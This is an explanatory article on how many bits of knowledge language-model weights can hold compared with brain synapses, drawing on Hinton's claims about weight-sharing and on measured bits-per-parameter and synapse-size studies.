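# How much AI models can store compared with human memory, and whether copies of a model can pool what they learn

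## What is being compared when a model's memory is set against a brain's?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are artificial neural networks. Each contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by working through enormous amounts of text. Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research helped make these networks possible, has argued since 2023 that they have two advantages over a human brain, in how much they hold and in how they share what they learn. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), Hinton said that the biggest chatbots have only about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a brain, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion connections". In June 2026, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz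 that many copies of one model can each read different data and then "change all their weights by the average of what everybody wants" (reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). He added that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", and that each benefits from the experience of all the others.

### Weights, synapses and training

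A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. In a conversation transcribed by the language-learning site VoiceTube, Hinton explains that a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and sends an output only if the sum is big enough. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 1 and 2 along connections with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is negative, so the unit sends nothing. If the second weight is raised to −0.2, the sum becomes 0.1 and the unit sends an output. Changing a weight can therefore change the network's behavior even when the inputs stay the same. Weights are also called parameters, and they hold what a model keeps from its training.

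The brain's counterpart is the synapse, a junction between two neurons (nerve cells) whose strength changes with experience. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections among them, according to Fortune (2023). When Hinton compares a trillion with 100 trillion, he is comparing the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain. Both numbers count places where knowledge could be stored, but the amount each place can hold may differ between a parameter and a synapse.

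Training sets the parameters. The computer feeds the network a stretch of text, the network predicts the next word, and a formula scores how far off the prediction was. The computer then works out the gradient, a list of small changes, one per parameter, that would most quickly reduce the error on that text. It adjusts every parameter and moves on to the next stretch. The usual way of finding the gradient is backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through the network. In an interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures, Hinton gave the example of a network that labels a picture of a cat "dog". Backpropagation carries a correction back through the same connections, so that in future the network labels the picture "cat".

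Companies usually train a model at length on general text, then train it further on a smaller, more specific set, such as examples of good answers. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it also changes the model's parameters. Context is the text a model is given to work with, including the question, the conversation so far and any document the user has attached. If someone tells a chatbot a friend's birthday, the chatbot can use the date for the rest of the conversation without any change to its parameters. The date won't be available in a new conversation unless other software saved it and pasted it back in. Both of Hinton's claims are about knowledge in the parameters.

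### Mortal computation and the change of mind

For most of his career, Hinton treated the brain as the standard that machines had to reach. In an old, undated talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he estimated that human object recognition uses about a trillion synapses, and inferred that computer vision would probably need a similar number of parameters to compete.

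His current argument grew out of work on hardware that would use less energy. In late 2022 he gave a keynote at NeurIPS, an AI research conference, on *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*. The paper describes a training method that doesn't use backpropagation and that he thought the brain's cortex could more easily carry out. In the same talk he proposed what he called mortal computation, in which what a system has learned and the hardware it runs on "are inseparable", according to the ZDNET report that Benzon (2022) quotes.

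Two digital computers that run the same program on the same numbers produce the same results, so an engineer can copy a model's weights from one to the other and the second will behave just like the first. This reliability takes a lot of electricity and very precise manufacturing. An analog machine could do without both by letting some physical property of a component, such as how easily current flows through it, stand for a weight. No two components would be quite alike, but nobody would need to know exactly how each one behaved, because the learning process would adapt to the quirks of that particular device. But the learned settings would work only on that device, because the same settings would have different effects on another. The knowledge would therefore be lost when the hardware failed.

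By this definition a brain is a mortal computer. Hinton told Radical Ventures that moving the weights from one person's brain into another's would not work at all, because a weight's meaning depends on where the connections run and how each neuron responds. Uploading a person would also require copying all the wiring and its time delays, the behavior of every neuron and even the chemicals in the local blood supply. Mortal computers can pass on what they know only by teaching, in which a younger one learns to imitate the outputs of an older one. Engineers also do this between digital models and call it distillation. Hinton said a billion mortal computers would be like a billion toddlers, each of which has to learn from examples. He still recommended mortal computers, and imagined one with the power of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, inside a toaster, costing a few dollars and running on a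 few watts.

A few months later, Hinton drew the opposite lesson from the same contrast. TIME dates the change to February 2023, when he had a "slow eureka moment" and decided that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, only not yet scaled up to the same size. He described the change that October on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (transcript in CBMM, 2023). While thinking about analog computation and energy, he said, it had occurred to him that digital models, which run as many identical copies, might be the better design, and that they "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". For 50 years he had assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed it. He had considered the inability to copy weights an acceptable trade-off for a cheap toaster, but now saw it as the brain's great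 handicap.

By then he had made the sharing argument in public. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), describes mortal hardware and its "slow and painful" education, then digital copies that look at different data and average their weight changes. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he put it more bluntly at a technology conference earlier that month, saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech who sat on the October panel, also listed among the machines' "unfair advantages" that they can hand over what they have learned as batches of parameters.

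Hinton has kept the argument largely unchanged since. He repeated it in a lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024, which the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) records and Gardels summarized for the magazine Noema. He gave a lecture with the same title in Bristol in June 2025, and most recently made the argument in the 2026 interview. Kantrowitz's write-up of the interview, Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, is mostly about Hinton's belief that chatbots are already conscious. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* includes the passage where Hinton makes the averaging argument while explaining how he stopped believing that brain-like machines would be smarter.

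Hinton's figures have varied more than his argument. In Fortune's account, the technology underlying ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any single person. In Brown's report, the figure is a thousand times as much. He told CBS only "far more". He also wrote, in the abstract of his MIT talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person", which is a claim about how much they can learn rather than how much they know.

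Hinton has given two explanations for the chatbot's larger store of knowledge. On CBS he credited "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", meaning a better learning procedure. In the MIT abstract he credited the ability of thousands of identical copies to look at thousands of different datasets and share the results. Both could be true, but a better procedure ought to get more out of each page, or more into each connection, whereas extra copies would only read more pages.

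### What a bit measures

Comparing a model's memory with a person's requires a unit that applies to both, and the usual one is the bit. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning which of N equally likely possibilities is true gives log₂ N bits, the power to which 2 must be raised to give N.

If all 365 days are equally likely, a birthday holds log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits of information. The figure falls between eight and nine because eight yes-or-no questions can distinguish only 2⁸ = 256 days, while nine can distinguish 512. The birthdays of a thousand unrelated people hold about 8,500 bits. Including the year of birth, if 80 years are equally likely, adds about 6.3 bits per person.

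Partial knowledge can also be measured in bits. Someone who knows only that the birthday is in January has narrowed 365 days to 31, which is a gain of about 3.6 bits and leaves about 5 to learn. A language model's knowledge is often partial in this way, because the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it assigns the right day a probability of one half, it is one bit short of certainty and has about 7.5 of the 8.5 bits.

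The amount of information in a fact also differs from the space a record of it takes up. "Ada's birthday is 10 December" is 29 characters long, including spaces, so a computer uses 232 bits to store it at the usual 8 bits per character. A reader who knows English and knows who Ada is, and lacks only the date, gains 8.5 bits of information from the sentence.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

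"How much can it remember?" could be a question about any of the following.

| Quantity | What it measures | In a library |
|---|---|---|
| Storage ceiling | The most bits that the physical states of a set of weights or synapses could distinguish | All the shelving in the building |
| Usable capacity | The most bits that a learning process can put into a network and get out again | The shelving that staff can fill and find books on |
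| Stored content | The bits that a particular model or person has in fact learned and can show | The books now there that a reader can find |
| Rate of learning | The bits gained from a given amount of experience, or in a given time | New books per delivery, or per week |

A storage ceiling can be calculated from the number of storage elements and the number of bits each can physically hold. If a computer stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, a trillion parameters have a ceiling of 16 trillion bits. If a synapse had four distinguishable strengths, its ceiling would be two bits. A new network whose parameters are random numbers has learned nothing, but its ceiling is the same as it will be after training. Usable capacity has to be measured by experiment because it depends on how well a learning process can fill the space. Dividing it by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter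 that researchers have measured for language models. Stored content depends on what the model or person has encountered. It cannot exceed the usable capacity and may be far below it.

Suppose a town library has room for 100,000 books and holds 50,000, while a college library has room for 70,000 and holds 35,000. The town library is larger by a ratio of 10 to 7, whether we compare capacity or books held. But comparing the town's books with the college's capacity makes the college look larger, 70,000 to 50,000, and comparing the town's capacity with the college's books makes the town look nearly three times as large. Mixing the two measures can exaggerate the difference or reverse it, and we can't tell from the resulting number that this has happened.

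Comparisons between brains and models can easily confuse storage capacity with stored content, because the figures that are easiest to find measure different things. Someone who multiplies 100 trillion synapses by a number of bits each, then compares the result with the facts a chatbot can recite, is comparing the brain's capacity with the model's content. Someone who compares the size of a model's file with what volunteers can recall in a memory test makes the same mistake in reverse.

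Hinton's first claim, as he words it, does compare like with like, because "knows far more" refers to stored content on both sides. Dividing by the number of connections gives content per connection. If a chatbot knows a thousand times as much as a person and has a hundredth of the connections, each of its connections carries 100,000 times as much. With the "hundreds of times" in Fortune, the ratio is in the tens of thousands, and if the chatbot knew only as much as a person, it would still be 100. Checking any of these ratios requires measuring what the chatbot and the person know in the same unit. Inferring that the chatbot has a better way of acquiring knowledge also requires measuring how much each had to read or live through, since the chatbot might know more because it took in more.

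The second claim concerns the rate of learning, which can differ depending on whether it is measured per experience or per day. Suppose a thousand copies each read a different book today and pool everything they took from it. Together they have done a thousand days' reading in one, but no copy has learned more per page than it would have alone. Hinton's trillion bits is the size of the message that passes between the copies, about one bit per connection at his figures. That is different from the amount of new knowledge a copy gains, just as the sentence about Ada used 232 bits to deliver a date worth 8.5 bits.

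## How many bits can a language model's weights hold?

A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible sets of weights, because each set is a string of bP ones and zeros. Suppose someone picks one of M equally likely collections of facts and trains the model on it. If M exceeds 2^(bP), at least two collections must produce identical weights, and nobody can tell from the model's answers which of the two it learned. So the weights can hold at most bP bits, whatever the training method. For example, three parameters of 2 bits each have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings, so they can hold at most 6 bits, which is too few to store a birthday because there are 366 possible dates.

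A model with 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 bits per parameter. Researchers have measured how much of that capacity training can fill by giving small models data whose information content they knew exactly. Most of their results lie between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

### Invented people

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge Wikipedia contains, and test scores are a poor substitute. On one set of world-knowledge questions, a LLaMA model (from Meta) with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% and a version a tenth of the size scored 48.9%. The larger model's score is 1.3 times as high, but that is little reason to think it holds only 1.3 times the knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by using facts about invented people, because they could calculate how many bits those facts contained.

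A computer gave each person a name and picked six details at random: one of 2 genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers. There are about 2^47.6 possible combinations, so each person's details carry about 47.6 bits, 16 of them from the birth date. The names came from a pool of 160 million, so learning which ones are in use adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people. The computer then wrote the details as short biographies, using 50 sentence patterns for each detail and shuffling the order, so that a model was rarely given the same text twice.

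To count what a model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li looked only at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry a fact. A model earns nothing for predicting the end of "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". Leaving out some minor terms, the count is

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − m₁) + (log₂ S₀ − m₂)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details and P the number of parameters. The terms m₁ and m₂ are the bits the model still lacks about a name and about a person's details, each of them minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand to a person's correct details, it lacks about 10 bits and has learned the other 37.6.

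Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that a network can't predict this well, on average over random data, unless its weights have at least that many bits' worth of possible settings. The proof requires random data because a programmer could write one known set of facts into the software that runs the network, and the parameters then wouldn't need to store them.

They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each person's facts, capacity peaked at a little over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly all of the data when it amounted to 1.8 bits per parameter or less. The shape of the network made little difference. Like almost all large language models, GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral are transformers, which alternate attention layers that move information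 between tokens with MLP layers that process each token separately. GPT-2 reached 2 bits per parameter even without MLP layers, where many researchers had thought models mainly stored facts.

A model that can complete a biography can't necessarily answer questions about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by fine-tuning each model on questions about half of the people and then asking it about the other half. The models could answer questions about nearly everything they had memorized, and only those filled to the limit fell noticeably short, by a factor of 1.2. This result depended heavily on the varied wording of the biographies. When each person had a single fixed biography, models stored almost as many bits but, as the same researchers had found earlier, could answer close to none of the questions. A user could retrieve those bits only by typing the start of the original text.

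They infer from the figure of 2 bits per parameter that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The 14 billion figure is simple multiplication, but the comparison rests on a guess. They estimate that the two sources contain 20.5 billion words and "believe" that these hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than about 0.7 bits per word.

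### Exposures and junk

Models stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, GPT-2's capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. LLaMA and Mistral did up to 1.3 times worse than that, because they use a kind of MLP layer that is harder to train. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, so a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States a thousand times and to a village's founding date once.

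Other text in the training data can greatly reduce how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, so that seven of every eight tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model had stored about 0.05 bits per parameter, a twentieth of what it stored without the junk. The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts but can't have used up the space, since the model learned almost none of it. More exposures made up most of the difference. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity for the useful facts was still 3 times lower after 300 exposures, 1.5 times lower after 600, and 1.3 times lower after 1,000, when it reached about 0.8 bits per parameter.

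When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to 2-fold, and after 300 exposures it disappeared, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. A company could similarly put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm even without labels. But a company's training data includes a lot of web text that resembles the harmful junk, so 2 bits per parameter is a best case for rarely mentioned facts.

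### Precision

Engineers often round a trained model's parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization, so that the model takes up less memory. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded 16-bit parameters to 8 bits, capacity stayed at 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the 8 bits used to store each one. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Two 4-bit parameters take up the same space as one 8-bit parameter but together hold only 1.4 bits, so an 8-bit model holds more than a 4-bit model in a file of the same size.

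They suspected that a model would do better if it trained at low precision from the start. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this on the same kind of biographies, with models of 2.5 million to 50 million parameters. At 8 bits, the largest model kept 75% of the capacity of a 16-bit model, and the others kept more than 90%. At 4 bits, the smallest model kept 89%, far more than after rounding, but the largest kept only 32%. They also trained models whose main layers allowed each weight just three values. Such a weight can hold at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the smallest of these models kept 36% of the 16-bit capacity, while the largest kept 6%.

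Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured capacity throughout training and found that the larger three-valued models first learned the facts and then lost most of them. A lack of room in coarse weights wouldn't explain why size mattered, because the number of people grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, caused this collapse. Training usually lowers the rate gradually, and a 25-million-parameter model collapsed when it spent a few hundred exposures in one intermediate range. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised capacity 4.3-fold in the largest model. The usual measure of prediction error barely reflected the collapse. At 25 million parameters, three-valued weights made that error 1.6 times worse but cut stored knowledge 11-fold. One of three 16-bit models at the largest size collapsed in the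 same way, so low precision seems to worsen a general weakness of training.

### Computation without storage, and storage without computation

Hinton counts connections, but a network doesn't have to use each connection exactly once per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is split into many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li built such models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Capacity fell 1.3-fold, to roughly 1.5 bits for every parameter in the model, or 1.5-fold when the model saw each fact only 100 times. It should have fallen about 11-fold if storage depended on the parameters in use. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) provides less precise evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that the word knowledge of two small mixture-of-experts models survived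 heavy quantization well, and takes this as a sign that stored parameters protect knowledge whether or not a given token uses them.

Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped and ordinary models of 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, showing them each biography 1,000 times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so using the same weights four times per token did not increase how much the model could store.

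Looping did make the models better at using what they had stored. Zhu and colleagues gave them long arithmetic problems to solve without writing down any steps. On problems of 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11% right, and the same model looped four times got 92%. Their full-size looped models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. A looped model can therefore score as well as an ordinary model about three times its size without storing more facts per parameter.

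### Random strings

A model can also give a right answer that it never memorized. Asked for 2¹⁰⁰, it might recall the 31 digits from its training data or work them out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines memorization as compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text in fewer bits. Standard compression methods can use the model's predictions to encode a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text.

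A model that predicts English well can encode an English text in fewer bits even if it has never seen that text. Morris and colleagues therefore compared the model with a reference model that knows the language in general, and counted only the further reduction in bits. To measure capacity, they avoided this problem by training on random strings, which have no grammar to learn and where knowing one string doesn't help with the next. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen independently from 2,048 equally likely options. A token therefore contains 11 bits, and a string contains 704. If a string takes only 100 bits to encode after training, the other 604 must be in the weights.

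Morris and colleagues trained networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized the smaller sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total memorized leveled off at an amount proportional to the number of parameters. They put the capacity at 3.64 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the figure ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, with an average of 3.51. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits doubled the theoretical maximum but raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83, so training left almost all of the added bits unused.

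Neither paper explains why this is nearly twice the figure for biographies, but two differences probably matter. A model trained on biographies also has to use some of its capacity to learn sentence patterns and the spellings of 300 universities, which the count leaves out. The random strings were also repeated far more often in training. A model with 6.9 million parameters reaches its capacity at about 36,000 strings, and over a million training steps of 2,048 strings each, it was trained on every string more than 50,000 times.

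When random data exceed a model's capacity, the model can't store the surplus. Morris and colleagues found that with real text, a model that runs out of room can use patterns instead. A model's predictions of unseen text got worse as the amount of web text it was trained on approached its capacity. Past that point, the predictions improved quickly, and the model memorized individual passages less. One theory the researchers offer is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to use the same storage for what the passages have in common, which is the language. With enough text, the models reproduced passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

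Large models are trained well past this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of that text. A model with Hinton's trillion connections could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits if the results for small models carry over. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) starts from a similar range, 2 to 4 bits per parameter, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models already in use. Applying these results to such large models is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the biography experiments had half a billion parameters and the largest in the random-string measurements had only about 20 million.

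### How far the figure moves

Companies often adapt a model by freezing its weights and training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, whose effect is added to the original. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, the simplest adapter, called rank-1, is two lists of 1,000 numbers. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other gives a correction for all million entries. A rank-16 adapter uses sixteen such pairs of lists. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-string test to adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters.

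| What Tan and colleagues trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

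The result for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. Adapters hold less per parameter, and their placement affects how much they hold as much as their size does. All the measurements were still rising slowly when training ended, so they are lower bounds. Rank-1 adapters on two much larger models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.2 and 2.0 bits per trainable parameter after only 16,000 steps. The adapter on the smaller model reached 2.5 bits after further training.

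Tan and colleagues traced one very low reading to its cause. A rank-16 adapter on a frozen network of random, untrained weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the network's output layer was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter learned. When they added a single trainable number that scaled up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than it did on a trained model with the same addition. The low reading is therefore not evidence that an adapter needs a trained model underneath it.

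They also hid secret numbers in an ordinary fine-tuning task, this time using an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, which gave it more than enough capacity. A random eight-digit number contains about 26 bits. The model retained 4.5 of those bits after 3 exposures, 19 after 12 and 24 after 48. A model with spare capacity can thus learn a fact in a few dozen exposures, while filling one to its limit takes the thousand used in the biography experiments. When fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and gets a reward for the right ones, it stored none of the secrets because it almost never guessed one and so got almost no reward to learn from.

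The adapter stored even less from ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on 2,000 addition problems with the correct answers supplied, it held about 193 bits specific to those problems, although at 2 bits per parameter it had room for more than 4 million.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports an unusually low figure for whole models, 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye trained networks to attach random labels to random inputs and counted the bits in the labels. They needed to know how much their networks could memorize because they were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later finds the rule that lets it answer new ones.

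That is less than a quarter of the figure Morris and colleagues found by a closely related method, but the conditions were much less favorable to memorizing. The six networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. During training, Song and Ye randomly switched off a fifth of the signals in part of the network (dropout) and kept shrinking all the weights towards zero (weight decay). Both practices discourage a network from relying on the exact values that memorizing requires. They also stopped training after 100 passes without improvement. They describe their figure as the storage these networks achieved rather than an upper limit for the design, which seems right. They didn't test which condition mattered most.

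### Facts that seem to need hardly any parameters

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues reported a result that at first looks incompatible with any fixed number of bits per parameter. Each of their facts had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but a computer picked the object at random. For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall all of them. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token.

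Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings with unusual care. As the number of facts N rose from 45 to 49,920, the width the network needed rose only from about 3 to 19. It grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, closely following the curve 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09. The number of parameters in the layer depends on the square of the width, so it also grows far more slowly than the number of facts. They suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicate.

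The counting bound shows that this account is incomplete. In the largest set, each object is one of 16,640 possibilities and takes 14 bits to specify, so all the facts together hold 700,000 bits. The layer has 4,617 parameters, so each would have to hold 152 bits, but the computer stores a parameter in 16 or at most 32 bits.

The rest of the information is in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so each entity added a row, which was 19 numbers long in the largest network. With 16,640 entities and 3 relations, the table has about 316,000 parameters. Adding the layer's 4,617 parameters and dividing 700,000 bits by the total gives 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report the same calculation for every size they tested.

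| Facts | Width needed | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, layer only | Bits per parameter, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 95% | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The logarithm and the constant describe the same result. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and each fact takes log₂ n bits if there are n entities to choose from. In a large network nearly all the parameters are in the table, so each entity's row has to store 3 × log₂ n bits, and the row contains as many numbers as the network is wide. If the width grows in proportion to log n, the bits per parameter settle at a fixed value. Extending the fitted curve far beyond the measured range lowers that value to about 1.6, so the curve gives no reason to expect more than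 2.2 at larger sizes.

The figure is also similar when the table is small. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and a single relation, a width of 6 was enough, and almost all the parameters were in the table. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45, and three quarters of the parameters were in the layer. Counting all parameters, the first network stored 2.2 bits per parameter and the second stored 1.8. They also stacked layers at a fixed width of 8. The number of facts a network could hold grew more slowly than the number of layers, but bits per parameter fell only slightly, from 2.0 with one layer to 1.9 with sixteen.

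A large language model has a fixed vocabulary and represents an unfamiliar name with several tokens, so a new person doesn't add a row of parameters. Basareh and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the logarithmic law holds in that setting. They make a stronger case against earlier methods. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, as some earlier studies had, the number of parameters their networks needed grew faster than the number of facts, so careless training can easily make capacity look smaller than it is.

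A mathematical result suggests that transformers might be able to store even more. Takumi Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can memorize the labels of N different inputs with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. A million yes-or-no answers would then take on the order of a thousand parameters.

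But a million random yes-or-no answers hold a million bits, so by the counting bound a thousand parameters can store them only if each has at least a thousand bits. The theorem permits this because it lets the precision of the parameters increase as their number goes down. In principle, one weight written out to a thousand binary digits could list a thousand answers, provided the rest of the network could pick out the right digit. Kajitsuka and Sato account for the added precision by multiplying the bits per parameter by the number of parameters to get the size of the whole model. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and the networks that Morris and colleagues trained made almost no use of the second 16 bits of their 32-bit parameters. Storing a million random answers takes at least 62,500 parameters at 16 bits each, and half a million at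 the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

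## How many bits could the brain's synapses hold?

Engineers choose how many bits each model parameter has, but neuroscientists have to measure how many different strengths a synapse can have and how precisely experience sets them. Even a synapse with a thousand possible strengths would store nothing if its strength were unrelated to what the animal had learned.

### Two synapses with one history

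The best-known figure, 4.7 bits per synapse, comes from a block of rat brain measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometers. For *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed all 449 synapses in the block from electron microscope images. The tissue came from area CA1 of the hippocampus, which helps form new memories of facts. Most synapses there connect an axon, the fiber that carries one neuron's output, to a spine, a small knob on one of the branches (dendrites) that collect another neuron's inputs. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from the volume of its spine head.

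Measuring how precisely experience sets a synapse's strength requires comparing two synapses that have had the same experience. Such pairs occur naturally when one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, because both receive the same incoming signals and belong to the same stretch of the receiving neuron. If experience determines strength, the two should match, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

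Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs, 10 from the main block and 7 from two other rats. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the two head volumes by their average. The median ratio was 0.083, about the same as for heads of 0.092 and 0.108 cubic micrometers. Small pairs matched as closely as large ones. When the same axon made synapses on different dendrites, the ratio was 0.39, and the sizes matched no better than those of random pairs. The chance that 17 pairs drawn at random from the block would match as well as the real ones is about 1 in 5,000.

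The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of distinguishable levels, N, is the number of steps of a fixed ratio that fit into that range:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z)

Here z sets how far apart neighboring levels must be. Bartol and colleagues chose a z of about 1.015, which makes each level 17% larger than the one below. Since 1.17²⁶ is about 60, 26 levels fit, enough to store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. They regard this as a minimum, because errors in measuring the volumes would make the pairs look less alike than they are.

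The choice of z is a convention borrowed from the study of human perception. With this choice, a synapse whose history should put it at a certain level will be closest to that level 69% of the time and closer to a neighboring one 31% of the time. Requiring 76% instead gives 23 levels, or 4.5 bits. Under either standard, someone who read the level from the spine's size would often be wrong. At the 69% standard, these errors remove about 1.2 bits of information, so the spine's size would give about 3.5 bits about the strength the synapse's history should have produced.

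### Recounting the sizes

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the main block with a different method. They put the variation within its 10 pairs at 0.12 ± 0.046, higher than the earlier 0.083 because they used a different formula for standard deviation. For two values, their formula gives a result 1.41 times as large as the other common formula, and 0.083 × 1.41 ≈ 0.117. With 0.12, the 2015 calculation would have given 19 levels and 4.2 bits.

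Samavat and colleagues sorted 288 spine heads by volume. Starting from the smallest, they put every head that varied from it by less than 0.12 into one bin, then started a new bin with the next head, and so on. This gave 24 bins (± 5.4). If all the bins were equally full, knowing a spine's bin would give log₂ 24 ≈ 4.59 bits (± 0.37). But the fullest bin held 36 spines, an eighth of the total, so finding that a spine belongs to it gives only 3 bits. The average over all the spines was 4.1 bits (± 0.39).

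The new method is much less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an older study raises its count from 24 levels to 25, but would raise the 2015 method's count from 26 to 39.

This still doesn't show that a synapse stores 4.1 bits about past experience. The width of a bin is the median variation within a pair of synapses with the same history, so half the pairs differ by more than that and can't share a bin. Two synapses with the same history would therefore usually end up in different bins. The 4.1 bits measure how much synapses vary in size, and history accounts for only part of that variation.

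By the same measure, synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, hold less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports only 5 sizes there, or 2 bits. Thirty minutes after researchers induced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses used as a model of learning, there were 10 sizes, or 3 bits. The increase lasted at least two hours, so the most a synapse can store can change with use.

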